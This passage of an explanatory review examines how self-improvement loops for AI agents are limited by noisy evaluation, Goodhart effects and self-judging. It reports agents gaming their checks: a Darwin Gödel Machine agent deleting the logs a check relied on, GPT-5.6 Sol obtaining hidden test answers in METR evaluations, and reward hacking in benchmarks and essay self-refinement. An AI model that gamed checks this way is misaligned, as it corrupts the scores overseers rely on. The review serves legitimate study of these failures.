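With 60 tasks, the stricter gate stops the decline but accepts only one candidate in a hundred, and progress is about 275 times slower than without noise. With 31,000 tasks, the loop does almost as well as it would with a perfect evaluator, but evaluating each proposal takes an enormous amount of work. Of these four options, using 460 tasks with the stricter gate gives the most progress per task.

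### Noise floors in other kinds of search

Gradient descent has the same problem when it estimates the slope from a random batch of examples. In the earlier example, the loss was 2w² and the slope 4w. Suppose each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the loss falls quickly at first and then hovers around an average of 0.031, because near the minimum the random part of each step is as large as the useful part. With a step size of 0.01, it hovers around 0.0026, about twelve times lower, but each step closes only 4% of the remaining distance instead of 40%. Engineers call this level a noise floor. In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro proved that this kind of search can still reach its target exactly if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, so the floor comes from keeping the step size fixed.

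In the early 2000s, Dirk Arnold and Hans-Georg Beyer analysed how noisy scores affect evolution strategies, which improve a list of numbers by random variation and selection. On a simple bowl-shaped problem, the search approaches the best point and then stalls some distance from it, because the candidates there differ so little that noise determines which are selected. The remaining error grows with the noise and the number of variables, and it shrinks if each generation is larger and averages several of its best candidates.

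Biology has a version of this limit. By chance, a helpful mutation can die out and a slightly harmful one can spread, which biologists call genetic drift. Selection has almost no effect on an advantage smaller than about 1/(2N), where N is the effective number of breeding individuals. For an effective population of 10,000, that is one part in 20,000. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch used this to explain why cells don't copy their DNA more accurately. Each improvement in accuracy brings a smaller benefit than the last, and once the benefit falls below the threshold, selection can't improve accuracy further. Lynch called this the drift barrier. In line with his explanation, bacteria, which have huge populations, usually have far lower mutation rates per generation than large animals.

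Population size plays much the same role here as the number of test tasks does in a self-improvement loop, except that a species can't choose its population size, while a developer can add more tests.

### The best score is usually too high

Noise also inflates the final result, because the highest of many scores tends to be a lucky one. If forty versions all have a true score of 50% and each attempts its own 60 tasks, the best of them will score about 64% on average. An inflated score can also stop the loop from improving. If the system keeps the recorded 64% as the score to beat, a later version with a true score of 55% will beat it only about 8% of the time. Retesting the current best version before each comparison avoids this but requires more evaluation runs.

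The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot probably contain such optimism. Its best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the loop used but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The initial agent scored 14.0% and 14.2% on the two sets, so the 50 tasks were not easier to begin with. The gain was therefore 24 points on the loop's own tasks and 16.5 points on the full benchmark, nearly a third less. The full benchmark includes the 50 tasks, so the gain on the other tasks alone was probably a little smaller.

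A gap of 7.3 points is about what the best of four or five equally good agents would gain by luck on 50 tasks, so selecting the top scorer could explain it entirely. The edits may also have suited those particular tasks, because the model that proposed the edits read logs of failures on the same tasks. The two scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Zhang and colleagues used the noise in preliminary runs to choose the 40% score an agent needed on SWE-bench to reach the 200-task test. On Polyglot, an agent had to solve more than 40% of ten tasks before it could attempt the 50-task test. Testing on so few tasks saves money but rejects many good agents. An agent that truly solves 40% of such tasks would pass only 37% of the time, and one that solves 30% would pass 15% of the time.

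### Capacity and the two-gate rule

The more versions a loop can produce, the more likely it is that one of them fits the test tasks by chance. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, proved a version of this for systems that learn from examples and can also change how they learn.

Learnability here has a standard definition. A family of models is learnable if, given enough examples from any source, a learner will probably choose a model from the family that is almost as good as the best one in it. The number of examples needed may depend on how accurate the result has to be, but not on the source.

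Whether a family is learnable depends on its capacity, usually measured by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can match under every possible yes-or-no labelling. Rules of the form "yes from k upwards" have a VC dimension of 1, because with two numbers no such rule can give yes for the smaller and no for the larger. A family that can match any labelling can also match random errors, so a good fit is no evidence that the model is right.

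Suppose a system predicts yes or no from the sign of a polynomial in one variable, and it may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its results on the available data. With ten examples, a polynomial of degree nine can match any labels, including random ones. If nothing limits the degree, no fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee that better results on the data mean better predictions on new cases.

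Wang, Dorchen and Jin pool every model the system could ever reach under its own rule for accepting changes. They prove that the system's task remains learnable if and only if this pool has finite capacity. Both halves of the proof apply classical results to the pool, and the new idea is the pool itself. Limiting the capacity at each stage is not enough, because a stage with a single model has zero capacity, but a system that can move through every possible one-model stage can reach every model.

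Their two-gate rule keeps a system on the safe side of this boundary. It accepts a change only if the change passes both gates:

- The measured error on a separate validation set must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is a bound on how far the measured error of any allowed model can be from its true error, and τ is a chosen margin.
- The new family of models must lie inside a reference family with a capacity of at most K, which the designers fix before anyone looks at the validation results.

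Each of the two measured errors can be wrong by at most ε, so every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ. The bound ε covers all the models in the reference family at once, so the system can reuse one validation set for any number of changes without an error budget. The rule also limits the number of accepted changes. For example, if the system starts with an error of 50%, the best allowed model has an error of 30% and τ is 2 percentage points, it can accept at most ten changes.

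This protection requires a lot of data, because ε is roughly √(K/n) for n validation examples. Ignoring constant factors, a capacity K of 100 and an ε of 1 point would take about a million examples. The rule also has its own noise floor, because it rejects any measured gain below 2ε + τ.

The theorem's assumptions fit a coding agent poorly. The theorem requires independent examples from one unchanging source, but users bring different work over time. Wang, Dorchen and Jin say that such data would need different mathematical tools. They also analyse one kind of change at a time, and note that a system that changes several things at once needs a limit on everything it could reach by combining those changes. Nobody has a good way to calculate that limit for prompts, tools and code, and they call this a key open problem. The guarantee also holds only if the system can't weaken the gates.

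A real agent has finite capacity because its memory is finite. If its scaffold can occupy at most 100 kilobytes, the scaffold has at most about 2^800,000 possible versions, so the agent's capacity is at most about 800,000. The theorem's condition then holds, but an ε of 1 point would require about eight billion examples, far more than anyone has.

Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. The theorem concerns the worst possible source of examples, and, as Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge, large neural networks often do well on new data despite having far more capacity than such theorems allow. Their proof that a system can destroy its own ability to learn assumes that the system values extra capacity for its own sake. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a score that an agent reached after thousands of unrestricted edits tested on the same tasks, but it sets no practical limit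 on how good the agent can become.

### Memory can amplify the noise

An agent that learns from its own experience carries the effects of chance events into later tasks. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) tested two methods in which an agent writes down lessons after each task and consults them later. Agent Workflow Memory stores step-by-step procedures from successful attempts, and ReasoningBank stores more general advice from successes and failures. The team ran each method three times on three benchmarks of web browser tasks, mostly with GPT-5-mini.

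They compared each method's spread between runs with that of the same agent without a memory, in each of the benchmarks' twelve subject areas. The spread was larger with a memory in 17 of the 24 cases, and more than 50% larger in 11 of these. On 180 tasks about the software site GitLab, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without a memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread in any one case, but the spread was smaller with a memory in only five cases, so the overall pattern is probably not due to chance.

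The order of the tasks also mattered. Two of the benchmarks, WebArena and VisualWebArena, begin with easier tasks, so the agents normally wrote their first lessons after tasks they could do. Ye and colleagues also ran the agents on the same tasks in two random orders. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Method and task order | WebArena | VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8% | 54.9% |
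| Agent Workflow Memory, usual order | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, random orders | 49.1%, 49.8% | 52.4%, 52.9% |
| ReasoningBank, usual order | 56.3% | 55.6% |
| ReasoningBank, random orders | 49.8%, 50.7% | 56.0%, 56.4% |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the score by 1.5 points with tasks in the usual order, which was not statistically significant, and lowered it by about 4.5 points with tasks in random orders. On VisualWebArena, random orders did not hurt its performance. So this kind of loop can make an agent worse, but how often this happens depends on the benchmark and the method.

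Some of the stored lessons were wrong. The agents could use only a browser, but their notes often recommended using programming interfaces. When a map website was slow to load, one agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. The estimate was sometimes close enough to pass, so the formula entered the agent's memory. The earlier in a run it was stored, the more often the agent used it later. Ye and colleagues recovered 31% of the lost performance by giving the memory-writing step clearer instructions, the browser's error messages and the marking criteria. They couldn't explain the rest of the loss.

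A gain in the score doesn't show that an agent is using its stored lessons either. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by tampering with what agents had stored, using four memory systems, 13 language models and 9 sets of tasks. Performance usually dropped sharply when they emptied records of whole past attempts or swapped them for records of unrelated tasks, but it changed little when they corrupted short summaries of lessons or replaced them with meaningless symbols.

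The clearest case was ReasoningBank, which gives the agent only summaries. When Zhao and colleagues removed the summaries, the agent's success rate fell on all four groups of WebArena tasks they tried, but replacing the summaries with nonsense had hardly any effect. So some of the benefit came from having text there, whatever it said. The researchers suggest that many summaries are too vague to guide an action, and that the models give more weight to what has just happened in the current task.

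In tests of question answering, tampering with either kind of memory made little difference, probably because the models already knew enough. Two of those tests used only 100 questions each, so they could easily have missed an effect of five points. Still, replacing a memory with nonsense is an easy check, like a placebo in a drug trial, and it can reveal a gain that doesn't come from learning.

### The price of smaller gains

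Noise in the evaluation puts an absolute ceiling on improvement only when the amount of testing is limited. Wu and colleagues' theorem covers this case, showing that a system with a fixed cap on comparisons at some point accepts its last change. If testing can grow without limit, the loop can detect any real gain, however small, but the amount of testing required rises steeply as the gains shrink.

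In the invented model, with 460 tasks per version and the stricter gate, the loop gains about 0.09 points per proposal, so one point of true improvement takes about eleven proposals and 5,000 task attempts. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's prices, testing the candidates alone would cost about $29,000. If typical gains and losses become a tenth as large as the system matures, each comparison needs 100 times as many tasks to be equally reliable, and a point of improvement takes ten times as many proposals. The cost per point then rises a thousandfold, to about $29 million.

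The amount of testing needed rises this fast only if the proposals and the evaluator stay the same. A better proposer might find larger gains or fewer harmful changes. An evaluator can also be nearly free of noise. AlphaEvolve's matrix methods are either correct or not, so even a tiny improvement is clear. Chess scores are noisy, but games take so little compute that Stockfish's developers can play enough of them to confirm tiny gains. Agents that do long tasks for people are expensive to test, and the expense grows as the tasks get longer.

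A project may also run out of fresh tasks before it runs out of money, and extra testing doesn't reduce bias. If real improvements have become rare and tiny, changes that exploit a weakness in the tests may be much easier to find.

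## What happens when the loop raises its score without getting better?

When a change exploits a weakness in the tests, more measurement only increases statistical confidence in the wrong answer. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The Goodhart effect, in which a proxy loses its value as it is optimised, is named after him. Self-improvement loops are especially exposed to it because they optimise a proxy in every round.

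### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a score can come apart from its goal.

In the regressional form, the loop selects agents that scored well by luck. This probably inflated the score of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on the Polyglot tasks used in the loop. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this form seems the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far to lower a surprisingly good score.

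In the extremal form, the score follows the goal in ordinary cases but not in the unusual ones that optimisation reaches. For example, AlphaEvolve proposed irregular functions with impossibly high scores because the scoring code's approximation of integrals was inaccurate for those functions. This form is harder to anticipate, because the score may look sound on every case anyone has checked.

The causal form arises when the loop changes something that accompanies success but doesn't cause it. Suppose full evaluations are too expensive, so designers instead count how many tests an agent runs on its own repairs, since successful repairs usually come with more tests. If this is only because easy tasks leave more time for testing, an edit that makes the agent run more tests will raise the score without fixing more faults.

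The adversarial form needs a second party that has its own goals and acts on the measure. In a self-improvement loop, the proposer can be that party if it pursues a high score and can work out how the evaluator assigns scores.

### The agent that defeated the check

Zhang and colleagues saw something close to the adversarial form in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. The team had the system try to fix this. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks, using a check that searched the agent's logs for signs of made-up tool use.

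Over 150 rounds, one agent legitimately reached a score of 1.67. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage, but without solving the problem. It had removed the records the check relied on, though its instructions forbade this.

A gate that goes by the score would have chosen the second agent. A statistical test would have confirmed the choice, since the agent could presumably repeat its perfect score on every run. An agent that earned its score honestly could not then have replaced it, because 2.0 is the maximum.

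An early version of *SpecBench* (2026), by researchers at Weco AI, reports that 73.8% of the optimisations agents made on Kernel-Bench (routines for graphics processors) and 46.8% on ALE-Bench (algorithm contests) raised the proxy score without improving results on the real task. These figures can include ordinary overfitting, so they don't show how many agents found a trick to raise the score.

### The curve of true quality

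Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of the answers changes as this optimisation continues in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a much-cited experiment on the Goodhart effect that predates these agents.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked how the large one scored its answers.

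They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training shifts the model towards answers that score well. To put the amount of optimisation on a scale, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for its square root, the true score R followed

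best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation stops helping. In both cases, the true score rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. A developer who watches only the proxy cannot tell that the true score has peaked.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best of ten answers has a true score of 0.83. The true score peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Halving β would double both the height of the peak and its distance from the start.

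Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, while β fell smoothly as the size grew. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the true score's fall after its peak mainly to the extremal mechanism. Normally distributed noise alone would make the true score rise more slowly than the proxy but would never make it fall.

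The researchers found the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so it was more than a fit to existing data. But the "true" score came from another network, and the language models were small members of the GPT-3 family. The researchers thought these models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

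*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, though a quadratic in d fitted about as well. Correcting for answer length, which models often exploit, didn't fix overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study gave no explicit law for the size of the preference data set, which would help people decide how much feedback to buy.

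### When the error has a heavy tail

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which excessive optimisation of a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. Long tails, where extreme gaps are relatively common, favour the harmful form.

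Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a common safeguard, a penalty on the KL divergence that keeps the optimised model close to the original. If errors in the reward are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best model reach any level of true quality. If they are heavy-tailed, some models get arbitrarily high rewards while being no better than the original.

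The KL penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds x is 1/x². Replacing 1% of a model's answers with ones whose errors exceed 10,000 would raise its average reward by at least 100 points. The KL divergence would be only 0.13, less than the 0.19 from always picking the better of two answers. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same shift would have a KL divergence of about 500,000, and any reasonable penalty would prevent it.

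The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, but they expect that some future sources of reward may not be. For a loop that tests agents, the type of score probably matters. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, which limits the size of any single error, but a score without an upper limit, such as a program's speed, could rise more from one trick than from all the real improvements combined.

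### A benchmark with faulty tests

Designers can also start with a bad measure. The Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA and the Huxley-Gödel Machine all selected agents on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI created that benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. In February 2026 it published an audit of the benchmark, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, and stopped reporting scores on it.

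The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one test imports a function by a name that appears nowhere in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

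OpenAI also found that the benchmark had leaked into training data. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning used the software's release notes, which it knew from training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

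Flawed tests and the language model's memory of published repairs probably don't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50%, because both were the same for every version. They matter more at high scores. At 80%, close to the record when OpenAI published the audit, only 100 of the 500 tasks remain unsolved, and as many as 82 of them could be flawed. A loop at that level would mostly select agents that guess unstated details or help the model recall a published repair.

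### One model, three results

The score can also depend on how the evaluator treats cheating. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent scaffold. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. The model sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

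| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest of three estimates puts GPT-5.6 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, but METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

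None of the three rules gives the true figure. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and discarding those attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. A gate that doesn't detect cheating would in effect count it as success, and so would favour whichever version cheats most successfully.

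### Why repeated rounds make it worse

A loop builds each round on whatever it accepted before, whereas someone who optimises a system once can inspect the result and throw it away. If the loop accepted a version of the coding agent with the new editing tool that suppressed error messages, every later version would start from that code. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator that rewards finished tasks and ignores permission violations. Such an evaluator may accept an unsafe repair and, if its bias stays fixed, may keep favouring repairs of the same kind.

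Rare exploits, like lucky false acceptances, become likely over a long run. If one proposal in a hundred contains an exploit that the gate would accept, a run of 100 proposals has a 63% chance of including at least one.

A loop can make a system worse while raising its score, even without an exploit. Moser and colleagues prove this for a score that counts the tasks an agent solves within a time limit, when the designers care about tasks solved in any amount of time. Suppose the first version solves 30 tasks within the limit and would solve 20 more with more time. Each new version solves one more quick task but stops solving five slow ones. After four rounds, the measured score has risen from 30 to 34, while the true score has fallen from 50 to 34. This happens without noise or an adversary, and the loop correctly accepts each version by the measured score.

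The proposer may also get stronger while the evaluator stays the same, and the evidence is mixed on whether this makes exploitation worse. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for both, so greater size alone didn't make the model exploit the reward model sooner. But neither model could reason about its evaluator, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. The danger probably depends less on a proposer's general strength than on whether it can find out how the score is calculated and change something that affects it.

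When a system can change more than one part of itself, the changes may adapt to each other. The system in *SIA* (2026) edits its scaffold and trains its weights against the same fixed verifier. Its developers warn that such adaptation can produce a combination that scores well but fails when either part changes slightly. They list this as a limitation but do not measure it.

### How well the remedies work

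Hiding the tests helps but isn't sufficient. Zhang and colleagues found that agents cheated more often on their invented-tool check when they could see the checking code, but the agent with the perfect score had not seen it.

Weco AI's later system, AIDE², hides more from the agent it tests. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent improves a program using public scores, and the loop then grades that program on private data the agent never sees. In an eight-day run, the loop tried 99 rewrites of the agent and accepted seven, which raised the private grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's own human-designed agent, which took two years to develop, scored 0.749.

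The researchers then measured reward hacking on a family of tasks that were not used for selection. The rate fell from 55% to 32% over the run, compared with 39% for the human-designed agent. So a loop can become less prone to exploiting its score without anyone asking for this. The hidden grades are a plausible reason, because a program that only exploited the public score would score poorly on the private one. But the researchers did no comparison run with visible grades, so the cause is uncertain.

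Moser and colleagues suggest a safeguard that takes less compute: keeping the budget per round small for speed and occasionally re-evaluating with a larger one. In their setting, a longer time limit would expose the loss of the slow tasks. Nobody knows how far the small-budget and large-budget scores could diverge if the proposer adapts to the schedule.

A second evaluator can catch what the first one misses, and it can change as the agents improve. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas. It improves a coding agent together with an AI reviewer that grades the agent's code. The reviewer stays the same for a period, and then a challenger replaces it only if the challenger does better on a fixed set of real code changes that people had accepted or rejected. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer,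 because scores from two reviewers aren't comparable.

The resulting agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, against 75.0% for the agent from a similar search that used only the benchmark's tests. This is direct evidence that a second signal can help, at least when it is checked against a fixed standard. In a separate experiment on scientific writing, the loop collected AI-written papers that the displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. This produced reviewers that were equally strict with human and AI work. The improved writers' acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but the panel that accepted their papers also consisted of AI models, so this is weaker evidence of real quality.

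The formula from 2022 gives some theoretical support for replacing the evaluator. If developers retrain the reward model k times along the way, and α and β stay the same, the final true score rises by β × d × log k. Four retrainings would add about 1.4βd. Retraining reduces only the part of the effect that β describes, not the regressional part. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not test this prediction.

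The fixed standard is still a proxy. Chen and colleagues argue in their survey that the quality of whatever replaces human judgment sets the exact limit on how good a loop can get. On the fitted curves, though, the final quality also depends on when the optimisation stops, because a loop can pass its peak and end up worse than it could have been with the same evaluator.

Human review finds exploits that don't show up in scores. Zhang and colleagues caught the defeated check because they could trace and read every change to the code. But review is slow and doesn't catch everything. Three experts examined each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and at least 82 flawed ones remained. Finding them took a much larger effort, focused on the tasks that models kept failing.

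### Does transfer to other benchmarks settle the matter?

Defenders of self-improving agents reply that the best ones also do well on tests the loop never used, where a gain due only to the Goodhart effect should disappear. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved two agents, each selected on a different benchmark, and each also beat the initial agent on the other's benchmark.

AIDE² offers stronger evidence because its benchmarks were more varied. Its final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on four outside benchmarks, including one that required it to improve the core of a physics-based weather model. None of the selection tasks resembled weather forecasting. The improved agents found the same kind of change to the model's calculations in all three runs on that task, while the initial agent found a comparable one at most once.

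These results show that the loops learned more than how to score well on their own tests, but not that all of the measured gain was real. An earlier AIDE² agent, from step 47, beat the final one on two of the four outside benchmarks despite its lower grade in the loop. The last two accepted rewrites therefore didn't help everywhere, though Srikanth and colleagues expected some unevenness because the grade averages different kinds of task.

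Bad habits can also transfer along with good ones. An agent that has learned to look for leaked answers will score higher on any benchmark that leaks them. A held-out test is most convincing when its grader works differently from the one in the loop, as with the separate measurement of reward hacking on AIDE². In that measurement, the final agent still hacked its reward at a rate of 32%.

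## How far can a language model improve by judging its own answers?

AIDE² graded its programs with data the agent never saw. Many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, have no such test because no program can mark the answers. An easy substitute is to let a language model mark its own work, so that one model is both the proposer and the evaluator.

There are two ways a language model can improve by judging its own answers. It can revise a single answer while working on it and keep nothing afterwards, or it can score many of its answers and then be trained on those scores, which changes its weights. Both depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce. This is true of sudoku, where anyone can check a completed grid, but not of every task.

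### Revising an answer

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses the same model to write an answer, give feedback on it, and revise it using that feedback, with a different kind of prompt for each step. The model sees its earlier versions and the feedback on them, and the loop runs for up to four rounds without any training.

In the Self-Refine paper, revision helped a lot on most of the seven tasks. It raised the share of programs that GPT-4 managed to speed up from 27.3% to 36.0%. In another task, the model had to include up to 30 given concepts in a text, and revision raised the share it included from 15% to 45%. The gains shrank with each round. Averaged over three models, the share of concepts included rose from 29.0% before revision to 40.3% after one round, 46.7% after two and 49.7% after three.

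Mathematics was the exception. GPT-4 solved 92.9% of the school-level problems before revision and 93.1% after it. ChatGPT solved only about three quarters of them, yet its feedback on 94% of its answers was that everything looked good. Accuracy rose by more than five percentage points when an outside source identified the wrong answers. So the models could correct some of their mistakes but usually couldn't find them.

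### Why accuracy fell without outside help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked at this weakness more closely in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

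| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds alone | After up to two rounds, stopping when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The last column reproduces the method of some earlier studies that had reported large gains. In those studies, the program compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop as soon as they matched, so the model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one and got another try after each wrong answer. Even random guessing would raise the score under that rule. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that took GPT-3.5's first answers and, where they were wrong, guessed among the untried options would reach 87.9% after two rounds, close to the 89.7% in the table.

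When a model isn't given the correct answers, it has to judge for itself whether to revise its response. In this setting, GPT-3.5 changed right answers on GSM8K to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

Huang, Chen and colleagues found two more flaws in earlier comparisons. The first was that revision, which uses several calls to the model, wasn't compared with simpler methods using the same number of calls. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine answers, reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. The second flaw was a weak starting prompt. In the concepts task from *Self-Refine*, the original prompt didn't clearly ask for all the concepts. Adding that request raised GPT-3.5's coverage to 81.8% on the first attempt, above the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after revision. Revising these answers lowered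 coverage to 75.1%.

These results concern reasoning. Revision may still help with style or safety, because models are better at recognising an inappropriate answer than a faulty argument.

### Essays that improved only in the model's opinion

Even for writing, a model's own scores can mislead. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had one copy of GPT-3.5 edit 23 human-written college application essays over five rounds, while another copy scored them from 1 to 10 and gave feedback. Three human graders then scored each version by the same criteria, without seeing the other versions.

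At first, the model and the human raters gave similar scores. As the editing went on, the model's scores rose far above the human ones, which fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both scores kept rising. This Goodhart effect occurred without any training, since the model's weights never changed.

A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so the problem wasn't just the use of a language model as judge. The gap was clear when the editor and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. With 23 essays per setting, though, a small gap would be easy to miss. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. A simple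 precaution is to have a copy that hasn't seen the editing do the final scoring.

### Training a model to correct itself

The models of 2023 had little training in finding their own mistakes. In 2024 Aviral Kumar and other researchers at Google DeepMind developed SCoRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning to teach this skill. The model attempted each problem twice and was rewarded for correct answers, with a bonus for correcting a wrong first attempt. Simpler training methods had mostly taught models to leave the first answer alone. On a benchmark of competition math problems, the original Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% right on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second. After SCoRe, it got 60.0% and 64.4%.

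Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, went further. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, using simple rules to check the final answer and the format. During training it began to stop partway through a solution, re-examine it and try another approach, though nobody had shown it examples of this. The model's accuracy on a demanding American school competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Other leading developers now train reasoning models.

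The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds for models in general. But both methods relied on an outside standard of correctness during training, although the trained model no longer needed it to answer new questions. It is also unclear how much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from correcting mistakes and how much from doing more work on each problem.

### Training on the model's own scores

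Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to do without an outside standard for most of the training. They started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. They then repeated four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of several thousand new prompts.
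2. The same model grades each answer out of five, three times, and the program averages the grades.
3. For each prompt, the program pairs the answer with the highest grade with the one with the lowest, and drops the prompt if the grades are equal.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The result is the model for the next round.

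GPT-4, a separate model, then compared the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 test prompts. Agreement with human graders measures how often the model ranked two answers in the same order as people did.

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human graders |
|---|---|---|
| After the human-written examples | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| After one round on its own scores | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.44% | 81.7% |

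The rise in agreement is the more interesting result, because it suggests that the model became a slightly better judge as it became a better writer. The average answer also more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and language models tend to favour long answers when judging. Yuan and colleagues compared 50 answers by hand and also preferred the later models, but it is unclear how much length contributed to these results.

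Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better. They ran only two rounds and expected the gains to level off.

### Judging the judge

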